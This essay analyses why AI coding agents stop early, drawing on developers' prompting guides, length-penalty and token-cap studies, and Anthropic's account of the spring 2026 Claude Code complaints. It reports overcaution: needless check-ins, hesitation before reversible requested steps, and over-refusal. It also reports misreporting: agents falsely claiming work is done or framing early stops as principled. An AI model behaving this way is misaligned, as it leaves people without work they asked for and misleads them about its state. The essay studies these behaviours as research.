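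In a chat, this habit wastes almost no time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has misunderstood a request, and that the user would need 30 minutes to undo the mistake. Going ahead without asking then wastes 1.5 minutes on average. If the user replies within a minute, asking is slightly better. If the user has gone home and will reply in ten hours, asking is far worse. A model that learned when to ask from people who reply at once would ask far too often overnight. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit, because a person who grades one reply at a time sees a considerate question but not the hours lost waiting for an answer.

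If a chat habit makes models stop early, they should stop at natural pauses, such as after a plan, a diagnosis or a first batch of edits, rather than after a certain amount of text or number of tool calls, as they would with a learned length limit. Their last message should leave an opening for a reply, and they should behave differently when they know no user is present. Developers' prompting guides offer some evidence on these predictions because they describe faults the developers saw in their own models and the wording that reduced them.

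### Persistence instructions from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1

*Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's guide to a model released in April 2025, recommends putting three reminders in every agent's system prompt. A persistence reminder asks the model to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". Another tells it to read files when it is unsure about their content instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards.

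OpenAI says the persistence instruction makes the model understand that its turn will span many messages, and keeps it from handing back control too soon. It writes that the reminders together turn GPT-4.1 from "a chatbot-like state" into a much more "eager" agent. This explanation is close to the chat-training view, but OpenAI offers no evidence about which part of training produced the chatbot-like state.

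The reminders, only a few sentences long, raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, by "close to 20%". OpenAI does not make clear whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's own harness. If that is the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 35% on the first reading and 46% on the second, so the gain was large either way.

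It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the persistence instruction. OpenAI reports that prompting for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, but gives no separate figure for persistence. The reminder about reading files could also have prevented many wrong fixes. The benchmark records only whether the agent fixed the bug, so the score does not show how many earlier failures were premature stops.

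OpenAI's full prompt for the benchmark warns more specifically that when the model says it will make a tool call, it must "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". The guide includes a sample response to a bug report that reads only "Typerror...". GPT-4.1 wrote that this was too vague to start debugging right away, listed what it needed to know, and said it would begin by looking through the project folder. In a chat, the user would now paste in the full error message. But GPT-4.1 also included the command that lists the folder's contents, so its turn continued. Without that command, the harness would have ended the turn and shown the user a request for more information.

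GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI advised developers on making it do less as well as more. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls the balance between acting and waiting for guidance "agentic eagerness". To make the model less eager, a developer can lower the effort setting, tell the model to stop searching once it can name the exact content to change, or limit it to two tool calls. Under the sample prompt, the model must report its findings after two calls and continue only if the user confirms, so an agent that checks in then is following its instructions.

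To make the model more eager, OpenAI recommends a higher effort setting and a longer persistence instruction. The instruction repeats the GPT-4.1 wording almost exactly, then forbids the model to hand back the turn because it is uncertain. The model should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the assumption when it has finished. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI also advises developers to set clear stopping points and to separate safe actions from risky ones.

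OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 may still end long tasks without a complete solution, but that "this behavior is promptable". The suggested prompt tells the model to act as a senior programmer who carries a change through testing without waiting for a prompt at each step. It goes much further than the GPT-4.1 version. If a user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, the model should also do x, because "it's very bad to leave the user hanging". OpenAI also suggests a to-do list that the model updates as it works. Before the turn ends, the model has to finish each item or cancel it with a reason.

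Chat habits may not fully explain why these models stop early. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1 can be so concise that its answers are incomplete, and that GPT-5 sometimes ended runs prematurely in its "minimal" mode, which allows very little reasoning. A habit learned from conversation would not obviously get stronger when a model reasons less. It might if the model needs reasoning to notice that it is in a long task and not a chat, but OpenAI does not report testing this.

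### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

In 2026 OpenAI's advice turned towards shorter prompts. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, which often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track. It recommends that prompts describe the outcome, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. Several of the sample prompts are meant to stop the model sooner. One tells the model to check after each search result whether it can now answer the core request with useful evidence and, if so, to answer. OpenAI warns that a high effort setting combined with weak stopping criteria can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searches.

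OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, published on July 9, 2026, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Outcome-First Prompting*, continues in this direction. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. The leaner prompts also dropped repeated instructions and examples and simplified the tool descriptions, so these results don't show that persistence instructions had become useless.

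OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as "proactive and persistent", and its advice mostly concerns what each kind of request authorises. A request to fix something authorises local edits and tests, while a request to explain or diagnose authorises only a report. This reverses the GPT-5.1 advice to treat "should we do x?" as permission. OpenAI also found that repeating rules such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model request approval for safe, expected steps. Some needless check-ins therefore come from the developer's prompt, and removing an instruction may reduce them more than adding one.

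The questions returned with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designed "to be a more effective collaborator". *Using GPT-6* explains that this makes the model more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and persist. OpenAI again recommends a persistence instruction, which tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "I want to..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after saying that it can.

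GPT-6 Astra is also more sensitive to text in its context, and OpenAI warns that unclear guidance in an instruction file may make it pause early. A quick way for a developer to find a stray "ask first" rule is to have the model name the file and quote the line that made it stop, although the model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, current in December 2026, gives similar advice. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The suggested prompt tells the model that if its final response would be a plan, a suggested next step or a request for a routine decision, it should take that step itself, if authorised, and tell the user what it assumed.

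The advice on persistence in the guides had shrunk by GPT-5.6 and grew again with GPT-6, a model that OpenAI considers better at staying coherent during long tasks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the habit is only a leftover from early chat training, because the habit should then have faded steadily as developers trained their models on more agent work. Lack of ability doesn't easily explain why a model that is better at long tasks also asks more questions. This is easier to explain if OpenAI trained the model to work with a person, and the same training made it wait for a person even when none was there. The guides don't record how often any of the models stopped early, so they don't show how large the change was.

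### Anthropic's instructions for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic met the same problem with its own models. When Claude Fable 5 stops early, Anthropic notes, a reply of "continue" is enough to set it going again. Its guide to Fable 5.1 says more about the problem. On complex jobs that run without supervision, Anthropic advises developers to add two pieces of text to the system prompt. The first tells the model how to act when nobody is there, and has five parts:

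- It opens by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". A question such as "Shall I…?" will therefore block the work.
- The model should proceed without asking when an action is reversible and follows from the original request. It should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.
- If the user is describing a problem or thinking aloud, the model should report its assessment and stop, without applying a fix.
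- Before ending its turn, the model should check its last paragraph. If that paragraph only proposes, analyses or asks about work that remains undone, the model should carry out the work at once with tool calls. It should also retry after errors, look up missing information itself, and not stop because the session is long.
- Before a command that changes the system, such as a restart or a deletion, the model should check that the evidence supports that particular action.

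The opening gives the agent that has edited 12 of 40 files a reason to expect no answer. Editing file 13 is reversible and within the request, so the second part covers it. If the model still writes "Shall I continue?", the check of the last paragraph should catch it, which the harness could not do because it does not read messages. The last part matters more once the model has stopped asking, since no person will see a mistaken deletion before it happens.

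Much of this text comes from the Fable 5 guide, which already covered the absent user, the rule about reversible actions and the check of the last paragraph. The exception for questions and the warning about system changes were in a separate passage, and Anthropic merged them into the main instruction for Fable 5.1. A developer who uses the new text therefore gets the limits along with the instruction to continue.

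The second piece of text addresses partial handback by making the user's request the scope of the work and telling the model not to narrow it quietly. If one of the 40 files is locked, the agent should edit the other 39 and report which one it left out and why. Anthropic recommends using both pieces. It says, without giving numbers, that the first alone keeps most of the effect and that the first piece's opening statement about the absent user "carries much of the effect". It advises developers to keep that statement as written.

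### What a one-sentence remedy shows

Telling the model that the user is absent gives it no new skill. If an agent stops at file 12 without that statement and finishes all 40 files with it, the agent was already able to finish them. Its mistake would be acting as though someone were at the keyboard. This fits the chat-training view well, since a user is present in most conversations.

In 2023, Aider got better results from GPT-4 Turbo by having it write diffs. This fits the same pattern, since the diff format and Anthropic's opening statement both change who the model seems to be writing for. The comparison is loose because Aider tested single edits rather than long agent runs.

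A skeptic can reply that a clear instruction can change nearly any behaviour. OpenAI wrote of GPT-4.1 that one firm sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct unexpected behaviour. If so, a sentence in the prompt could have overridden the early stops even if a length penalty or safety training had caused them. A successful prompt rules out a hard limit on ability, but it is much weaker evidence of which kind of training produced the habit.

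This reply is stronger against OpenAI's persistence instructions than against Anthropic's opening statement. A model might obey an order like "Keep going until the problem is solved" regardless of why it had been stopping, whereas the fact that "the user is not watching" should matter most to a model that was expecting an answer. But Anthropic's statement is not purely factual, because it also says that questions will block the work.

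The model may also have learned to respond to the phrase itself. Suppose that during reinforcement learning, prompts describing autonomous operation came with tasks on which only finished work scored well. The words would then trigger a trained way of working without the model inferring anything about who was present. Anthropic's advice to keep the statement as written is some reason to suspect this, since an inference about the user should not depend on the exact wording. Anthropic does not explain the advice, and it may not have tested other versions. Rewording the statement and comparing the results would help distinguish the two explanations.

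Developers measured all the effects reported in these guides by testing their own models, mostly on tasks that outsiders cannot inspect. The only figure for persistence wording is the "close to 20%" for GPT-4.1, which is the combined effect of three reminders on a model that did not reason before answering. Applying that figure to a 2026 model would be risky.

Some forms of premature stopping do not fit the view. An agent that wrongly reports all 40 files as done is not waiting for a reply. The timing of Fable 5's early stops may also count against the view, because Anthropic describes them as happening deep into long sessions, whereas a chat habit should operate from the first pass. But a small chance of pausing on every pass would still produce most stops in long sessions, because those sessions have more passes. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the rate of stopping per pass,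 which Anthropic does not report. The company also connects some wrapping-up in long sessions with countdowns of the remaining context, which is a separate explanation.

### The cost of asking less

Anthropic warns that its first piece of text can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, but does not say by how much. It advises developers to check that trade-off on their own tasks. Suppose the project with 40 files has two functions with the same name, and the developer has not said which one to rename. If the agent stops to ask, it gets no more work done that night, but if it picks the wrong function, it returns 40 wrong edits, perhaps with a confident summary, and a developer who doesn't notice may build on them.

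The GPT-5 instruction leans heavily towards the second risk, because it tells the model never to hand back when it is uncertain. The later guides are more moderate. Anthropic's second piece of text tells the model to ask when different readings would lead to materially different work, and only after it has done everything that does not depend on the answer. OpenAI similarly suggests that GPT-6 prepare a deployment completely before asking for approval, so that the user approves a finished result. This ordering does not settle which decisions need a person, but it reduces the time lost to waiting, because the developer comes back to a single question and a nearly finished job.

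Another remedy lets the model ask without stopping. OpenAI now suggests giving GPT-6.2 a tool that sends the user a question while the model continues with work that does not depend on the answer. Anthropic describes a similar tool for Fable 5 that shows the user a message or a partial result in the middle of a turn. Anthropic found that Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt explains when to use it.

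## The view that penalties on length teach models to stop short

Penalties on length might explain why GPT-5 stops early in its "minimal" mode, which a habit learned from chat does not explain well. Reasoning costs money and time, so developers train models to use less of it. On this view, a model that scored better for shorter attempts learned to stop short, and it still does so when the work needs a long attempt.

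Nearly all the published experiments measure written reasoning on maths, science, logic and coding problems rather than agents editing files, so any conclusion about agents is an extrapolation.

### How length enters the reward

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's reasoning longer. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes responses growing much longer during training while performance improved. The developers still limited this growth, because long reasoning takes a lot of computation in training and in use, and because people often dislike overthinking. Long reasoning also keeps users waiting, and some of it is padding, such as repeated checks of an answer the model already has.

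Kimi's length reward compares several answers to the same problem. For each one, the training software calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise 0. The software multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the main reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the length rewards before weighting are:

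| | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Whether a longer attempt is worth making depends on the weight. Let w be the weight, p the chance that a 2,000-token attempt is correct and q the chance that a 4,000-token attempt is. The short attempt earns p(1 + 0.25w) on average and the long one earns q − 0.25w, so the long one wins only if

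q − p > 0.25w(1 + p).

With p = 50%, doubling the length has to raise the chance of success by more than 3.75 percentage points when w = 0.1, and by more than 37.5 points when w = 1. A user with a hard problem would usually want the extra work for a much smaller gain.

The reward also has a flaw when every attempt at a problem is wrong. The main reward is then 0 for all of them, so only length affects which attempt scores higher, and training favours the shorter failures.

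### Penalties that cut too deep

Kimi's developers noticed that the length penalty could slow the early phase of training, so they left it out at first and added it later. In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead applied Kimi's reward from the start while training models on logic puzzles, with weights from 0.01 to 1. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy fell. At a weight of 0.1, the model's answers also became less varied as training went on, which the researchers take as a sign that it had stopped exploring.

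They then changed the reward in three ways. Only correct answers received a length reward, all correct answers within 200 tokens of the shortest one received the same length reward, and the length reward switched off whenever accuracy fell too far below its best level so far. On logic puzzles, responses during training were 40% shorter on average than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and scores rose by 14%. On maths problems, responses were 33% shorter and accuracy did not fall.

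A crude length penalty hurts performance most on hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly hurt results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. A more selective penalty cut average reasoning from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes another remedy, weakening the penalty on correct answers to problems the model rarely solves.

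The case closest to laziness comes from the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model that generates search queries. Its developers point out that the model can be brief for a good reason, because what the user wants is clear, or for a bad one, because it ignores the input and guesses something popular. A simple length penalty treats the two alike. As the penalty continued, the model stopped reasoning altogether before it had learned to keep its queries tied to the input.

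*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that applying length rewards directly could also make outputs longer, with the model repeating itself in cycles. Adding a length penalty therefore does not guarantee concise outputs, and stopping early does not show that a model was trained with one.

### Token caps that act like a penalty

A model can learn to be brief even when its reward has no length term. Developers usually cap the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning, because the compute needed for training can grow with the square of the length. An attempt that reaches the cap without an answer normally scores zero, so the cap acts as a length penalty that applies only at the limit.

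In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, each with a few billion active parameters, on hard maths problems under caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then tested them on AIME problems with much larger limits. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B under a 4,000-token cap raised its accuracy at that limit by 34.8 percentage points. When the trained model and the starting model could both use 64,000 tokens, the trained one was 30.2 points less accurate. It averaged about 5,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 27,000 for the starting model. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs.

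The researchers varied the training to find the cause. The table gives AIME accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B. The versions trained by reinforcement learning had a cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on hard maths | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on easier school maths | 20.7% | 72.0% |
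| Reinforcement learning on hard maths, with cut-off attempts made to give an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens and then made to answer | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The cap did the most harm where the model often reached it. On the easier school maths, few attempts reached the cap and the model kept most of its long-run accuracy.

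The supervised results also count against the view that short fine-tuning examples limit a model's output by their length alone. Naturally short solutions left the model's long reasoning intact, while solutions that software had cut off to the same maximum length badly damaged it. The cut-off examples show a model answering in the middle of unfinished reasoning, which could plausibly teach it to hand in work early.

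The evidence comes from small models, and only the main maths experiment used more than one training run per setting. Zavidnyi and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model represents the cap in some way or has just shifted towards the lengths that earned a reward.

### Forcing a model to reason longer

If a model's only problem is that it has learned to stop too soon, software that prevents it from stopping should recover the lost accuracy. The best-known attempt at this is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question and counted three.

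This method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The added word seemed to matter, because blocking the marker twice without adding any text produced no gain on the AIME and slightly lower scores on two other tests. Accuracy levelled off after about six interventions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that repeatedly adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects. The fourth "Wait" raised the s1 model's score and the fifth lowered it. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such tests arose because cutting the model off early had made it perform worse.

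Zavidnyi and colleagues tried the same method on the model they had trained with a 4,000-token cap. Their software removed the final answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit did not change, but scores rose by 2.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.0 points on a coding benchmark. The researchers conclude that the cap had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early.

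The test does not fully support that conclusion. The interventions drew out only about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens, leaving the model far below the 27,000 that the starting model averaged on AIME. A single word did not restore long reasoning, but the model may still have been capable of it.

Either way, these small models behave differently from Claude Fable 5, which resumes after a user types "continue". If a length limit had damaged Fable 5's long work as it damaged theirs, a one-word reply should not have been enough to get it working again.

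### Underthinking

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* to mean abandoning a promising line of reasoning too soon. Researchers also use it more broadly, for reasoning too little for the problem. The study covered two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard maths and science questions. Another model divided each response into "thoughts", which end where the response switches approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often.

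Their score measures how much of a wrong answer came after the model had already found a workable approach:

underthinking score = average over wrong answers of (1 − T̂ / T).

The score for an answer is 1 − T̂/T, where T is the total number of tokens in the answer and T̂ is the number up to the end of the first correct thought. If no thought was correct, T̂ equals T and the score is 0. In one example, the first thought could have led to the right answer and ended at token 411, but the model switched approach repeatedly and finished with a guess at token 7,681. The score for that answer is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

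The underthinking scores, averaged over wrong answers, ranged from 37% to 76%, with higher scores meaning more underthinking. A stronger model did not always underthink less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37% on the 2024 AIME, against 65% for QwQ, but on the hardest problems in a set of high-school competition maths it scored 65%, against 58% for QwQ.

The score depends on two other models that judged whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. In a check on 90 examples, they judged about 18% of the wrong thoughts to be correct. If such errors were independent, a response with ten wrong thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that was judged correct. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained a correct thought, but judging errors could account for much of that figure.

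Their other experiment, which does not depend on the judges, lowered the model's score for words that signal a switch to another approach. This made those words about 20 times less likely relative to the alternatives during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. A prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%. So at least some of the abandoned approaches were worth pursuing, and telling the model to persist did not make it pursue them.

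A length penalty cannot be the simple cause of this kind of underthinking, because the faulty answers are longer than the good ones. The behaviour closest to an agent quitting comes from another group's tests on radio puzzles, which Wang and colleagues cite. In those tests, reasoning models wrote "I give up" partway through.

### When more reasoning does not help

Developers have good reason to shorten much of what models write. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that reasoning models often generate their final answer early and then keep going, so cutting the reasoning at the right point barely changes performance. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) lists several studies in which accuracy levelled off or fell as length increased. According to *To Think or Not to Think*, accuracy on questions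 that a model only sometimes solves peaks when the reasoning is near the average length of its correct answers, and falls when it is much shorter or longer.

Among several attempts at one problem, the shorter ones are often better. Wang and colleagues tested running a model several times and taking the shortest answer. With four attempts, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 61% to 71% on the 2024 AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this is because short attempts tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start.

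The value of long reasoning depends on the task. In the *Budget Internalization* experiments, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token cap lost only 2.2 points on GPQA at the largest limit, while its average response fell from about 11,000 to 4,600 tokens. On the coding benchmark, it lost 1.0 point and used about a fifth of the tokens. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests models for overthinking and underthinking on separate sets of questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which it lists among the models that answer without a reasoning phase, scored 97.4% on the overthinking set and 32.1% on the underthinking set. A developer who tuned response length on questions like those in the overthinking set could easily miss a drop in performance on questions that need more reasoning.

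### Effort settings

Claude models have up to five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to behave differently at each level, so the setting selects a learned habit of doing more or less. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may keep models from learning one fixed length, because it ties brevity to a stated condition.

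Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Effort*, says the effort setting affects text and tool calls as well as reasoning. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, skip the introduction and confirm completion briefly. The setting also changes how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it gets through a job before checking in with the user. Anthropic writes that at lower effort Claude "would rather ask you for more context than spend tokens" working something out alone.

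Length pressure may lead to needless check-ins, which otherwise look like a chat habit, because ending a turn with a question takes few tokens. Low effort could also lead to false completion claims, since a model that skips the tests is less likely to notice that the work is unfinished. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, in long agent prompts at low effort, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. If an agent at that setting edits 12 of 40 files and asks whether to go on, its user may not know about the setting and will probably call the agent lazy.

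Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a program that never set the level drops to medium when it switches to the newer model. The same level also produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. For both models, Anthropic tells developers to test the levels again on their own tasks.

The rest of its advice varies by model and kind of work:

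- For Claude Fable 5.2, start at high, where most of the gain in ability is already present. Move to xhigh for the hardest long-running jobs if tests show an improvement, and keep max for rare cases.
- For Claude Sonnet 5.5, use medium for well-specified agent tasks and high for harder or longer ones.
- For Claude Haiku 5.5, use medium for most work and high for longer agent tasks.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, keep low for short jobs, and add an explicit checklist if the job has several parts.

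Anthropic notes that the max effort setting can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some less demanding tasks. A short reply is a poor sign of low effort, because the effort setting barely changes reply length on Fable 5.2.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets something wrong, Anthropic advises users to first check the context they supplied, then ask whether the model "did not try hard enough" or did not know enough. It recommends a higher effort level if the model made mistakes such as skipping a file, not running the tests or "bailing on a refactor partway through", and a more capable model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and was still wrong. Anthropic offers no data on how well this rule works, but the rule is a useful way to tell too little effort from too little ability.

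### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, which also affected Claude Cowork and the company's kit for building agents, but not its API.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
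| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The lower default effort setting is the clearest case of a product setting that users mistook for a lazier model. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company switched the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the program. After users complained, it added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

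Anthropic does not estimate how many of the complaints each change caused, but the dates offer some evidence. Of the three changes, only the lower default was in force until March 26. It lasted the longest, nearly five weeks, and affected everyone who had not chosen a level.

A programming error caused the lost reasoning. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions quicker to resume, Anthropic meant to clear that reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour, but the faulty code kept clearing it with every later request. The agent therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The model was not saving effort, though a user might well call the result careless. The error also made the service reprocess more text with each request, which Anthropic believes is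 why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The instruction to write less was added too late to explain the March complaints. It told the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Coding suffered even though the instruction limited only words. The model may use the text between tool calls partly to plan, though Anthropic does not say so and blames the instruction in combination with other changes to the prompt.

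The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems, either in tests or in its staff's own use. A separate change to the display may have added to the suspicion by leaving users with less evidence that the model was reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the program had begun to hide the model's reasoning from the screen, but that this did not affect the reasoning itself.

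Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were justified and that "the models themselves were not to blame". That conclusion fits the three changes Anthropic lists, but it fits another case less well. After reading five transcripts from one dissatisfied user, bcherny reported that every request had already been sent at high effort, so the default effort level was not the cause. The model had not reasoned at all in the passes where it made up facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, and it was right in the passes where it reasoned at length. The program let the model decide how much to reason on each pass, and he suspected that it had allotted too little. As a stopgap, he suggested a setting that gives the model a fixed reasoning budget.

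## The view that safety training makes agents stop and ask

Developers train agents to ask before risky actions, defer to the people they work for and stay within the task. On the safety-training view, agents apply these lessons too widely and also ask before ordinary steps.

Suppose an agent scores well in training when it asks before deleting a database, and badly when it deletes one without asking. The agent could learn to ask before permanent changes, but it could also learn to ask before large changes, or before any change to someone else's files, because the scores don't distinguish between these rules. Either of the last two rules would make it stop at file 12 of a 40-file edit to ask about the rest, even though the developer could undo every change.

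Uneven penalties would also encourage agents to stop and ask. If a grader deducts 100 points for a harmful action that nobody authorised and 1 point for an unnecessary question, an agent scores better on average by asking whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A developer who loses a night's work to the question might deduct 20 points for it instead, and would want the agent to go ahead unless the chance of harm was above 20%.

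Caution learned in safety training should make agents stop before steps that look consequential, such as deleting, deploying or sending something, whereas a habit learned in chat training should make them stop wherever a person would normally reply. An agent trained to avoid harm also has more reason to stop when nobody is there to catch a mistake, yet Claude Fable 5.1 stops less when Anthropic tells it that the user is not watching. This favours the chat-training view, though not decisively, because the same instruction permits reversible steps without asking, which would make an overcautious agent stop less too.

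### What developers say they train for

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, according to the company's study of how people use agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study calls training models to act on their own uncertainty "an important safety property" that complements permission systems and human oversight.

Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave, is more specific about when to pause. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid that delay, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely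 to be worth the delay just before one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, similarly advised models in 2025 to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and confirm before causing significant side effects that the user has not approved.

Neither company asks its models to check in before a reversible step that the user has already requested. If safety training causes such check-ins, the model must have learned something broader than the written policy.

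If safety training teaches agents to ask even slightly too often, it could produce many needless questions, because risky actions are rare. Among nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if an agent made 1,000 calls, about 8 would be irreversible. If it asked before all 8 and mistakenly before 5% of the other 992, it would ask about 58 questions, about 50 of them needless. This somewhat overstates the share of needless questions, because agents have other good reasons to ask.

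### Refusals, justified questions and needless check-ins

A refusal, a justified question and a needless check-in can all leave a developer with 28 unedited files, but these behaviours may have different causes.

An agent refuses when it declines work that it judges harmful or forbidden. Declining to rename a function because it handles passwords would be an over-refusal, since the job is harmless. A question is justified when the agent cannot answer it for itself and the answer would change what it should do, as in "Which of the two functions with this name do you mean?" An example of a needless check-in is "Shall I continue with the other 28 files?"

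Software can identify some refusals. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* states that the API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping when a safeguard blocks a request. But a justified question and a needless check-in both arrive as ordinary messages, so someone has to read them in context to tell them apart.

Standard safety measurements don't count needless check-ins either. To audit Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had other models probe it in about 3,200 simulated sessions and had a judge model score the results. Three of the scores concern uncooperative behaviour:

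- Over-refusal means refusing requests that are unlikely, on balance, to cause harm.
- Ignoring explicit constraints means breaking appropriate limits that the user or developer has set.
- Reckless tool use means taking consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse.

A model could improve on all three and still ask about every file.

### Hesitation in Claude Opus 4.8 and later models

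The clearest reports of hesitation come from people who tried Claude Opus 4.8 before its release in May 2026. Anthropic lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes of their feedback. The model often paused during interactive agent work to ask unnecessary follow-up questions. It also told users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls "a strange recurring issue". Caution about damaging users' files would not explain that advice, though training to look after their wellbeing might.

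Reckless and destructive actions had fallen substantially since the two previous Opus models. This is what the safety-training view predicts if the training that reduced recklessness also made the model hesitant. But over-refusals had fallen too, and a model that had become more cautious in general should have refused more. The feedback also cannot show that hesitation had increased. Anthropic writes that none of it was entirely new and that some of it disagreed with the company's measurements. (Opus 4.8 sometimes presented its early stops as principled, which matters more for the explanation based on graders.)

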